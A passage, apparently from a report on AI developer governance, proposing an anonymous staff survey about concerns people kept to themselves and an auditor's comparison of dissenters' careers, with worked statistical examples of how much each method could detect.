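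To measure dissent, an outside organisation could survey everyone anonymously, asking whether they had kept a serious concern about a release to themselves in the past three months. This would count silence instead of objections. If 40% of 200 people without the award said yes, against 27% of 200 people with it, the gap would be about 2.8 standard errors, again before allowing for differences between teams. Staff would have to trust that their employer couldn't trace their answers, especially at a company with a tool for searching internal messages.

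The company should also have an auditor apply the fifth test, which compares dissenters' later careers with those of similar colleagues. With 15 dissenters, the test would reveal only severe mistreatment. If 30% of similar colleagues were promoted within two years, four or five of the 15 should be too if treated fairly, and there would still be about a 4% chance that one or none would be. Several developers could get a useful answer sooner by giving their records to the same auditor, but they would have to let an outsider see how they treat dissenters.
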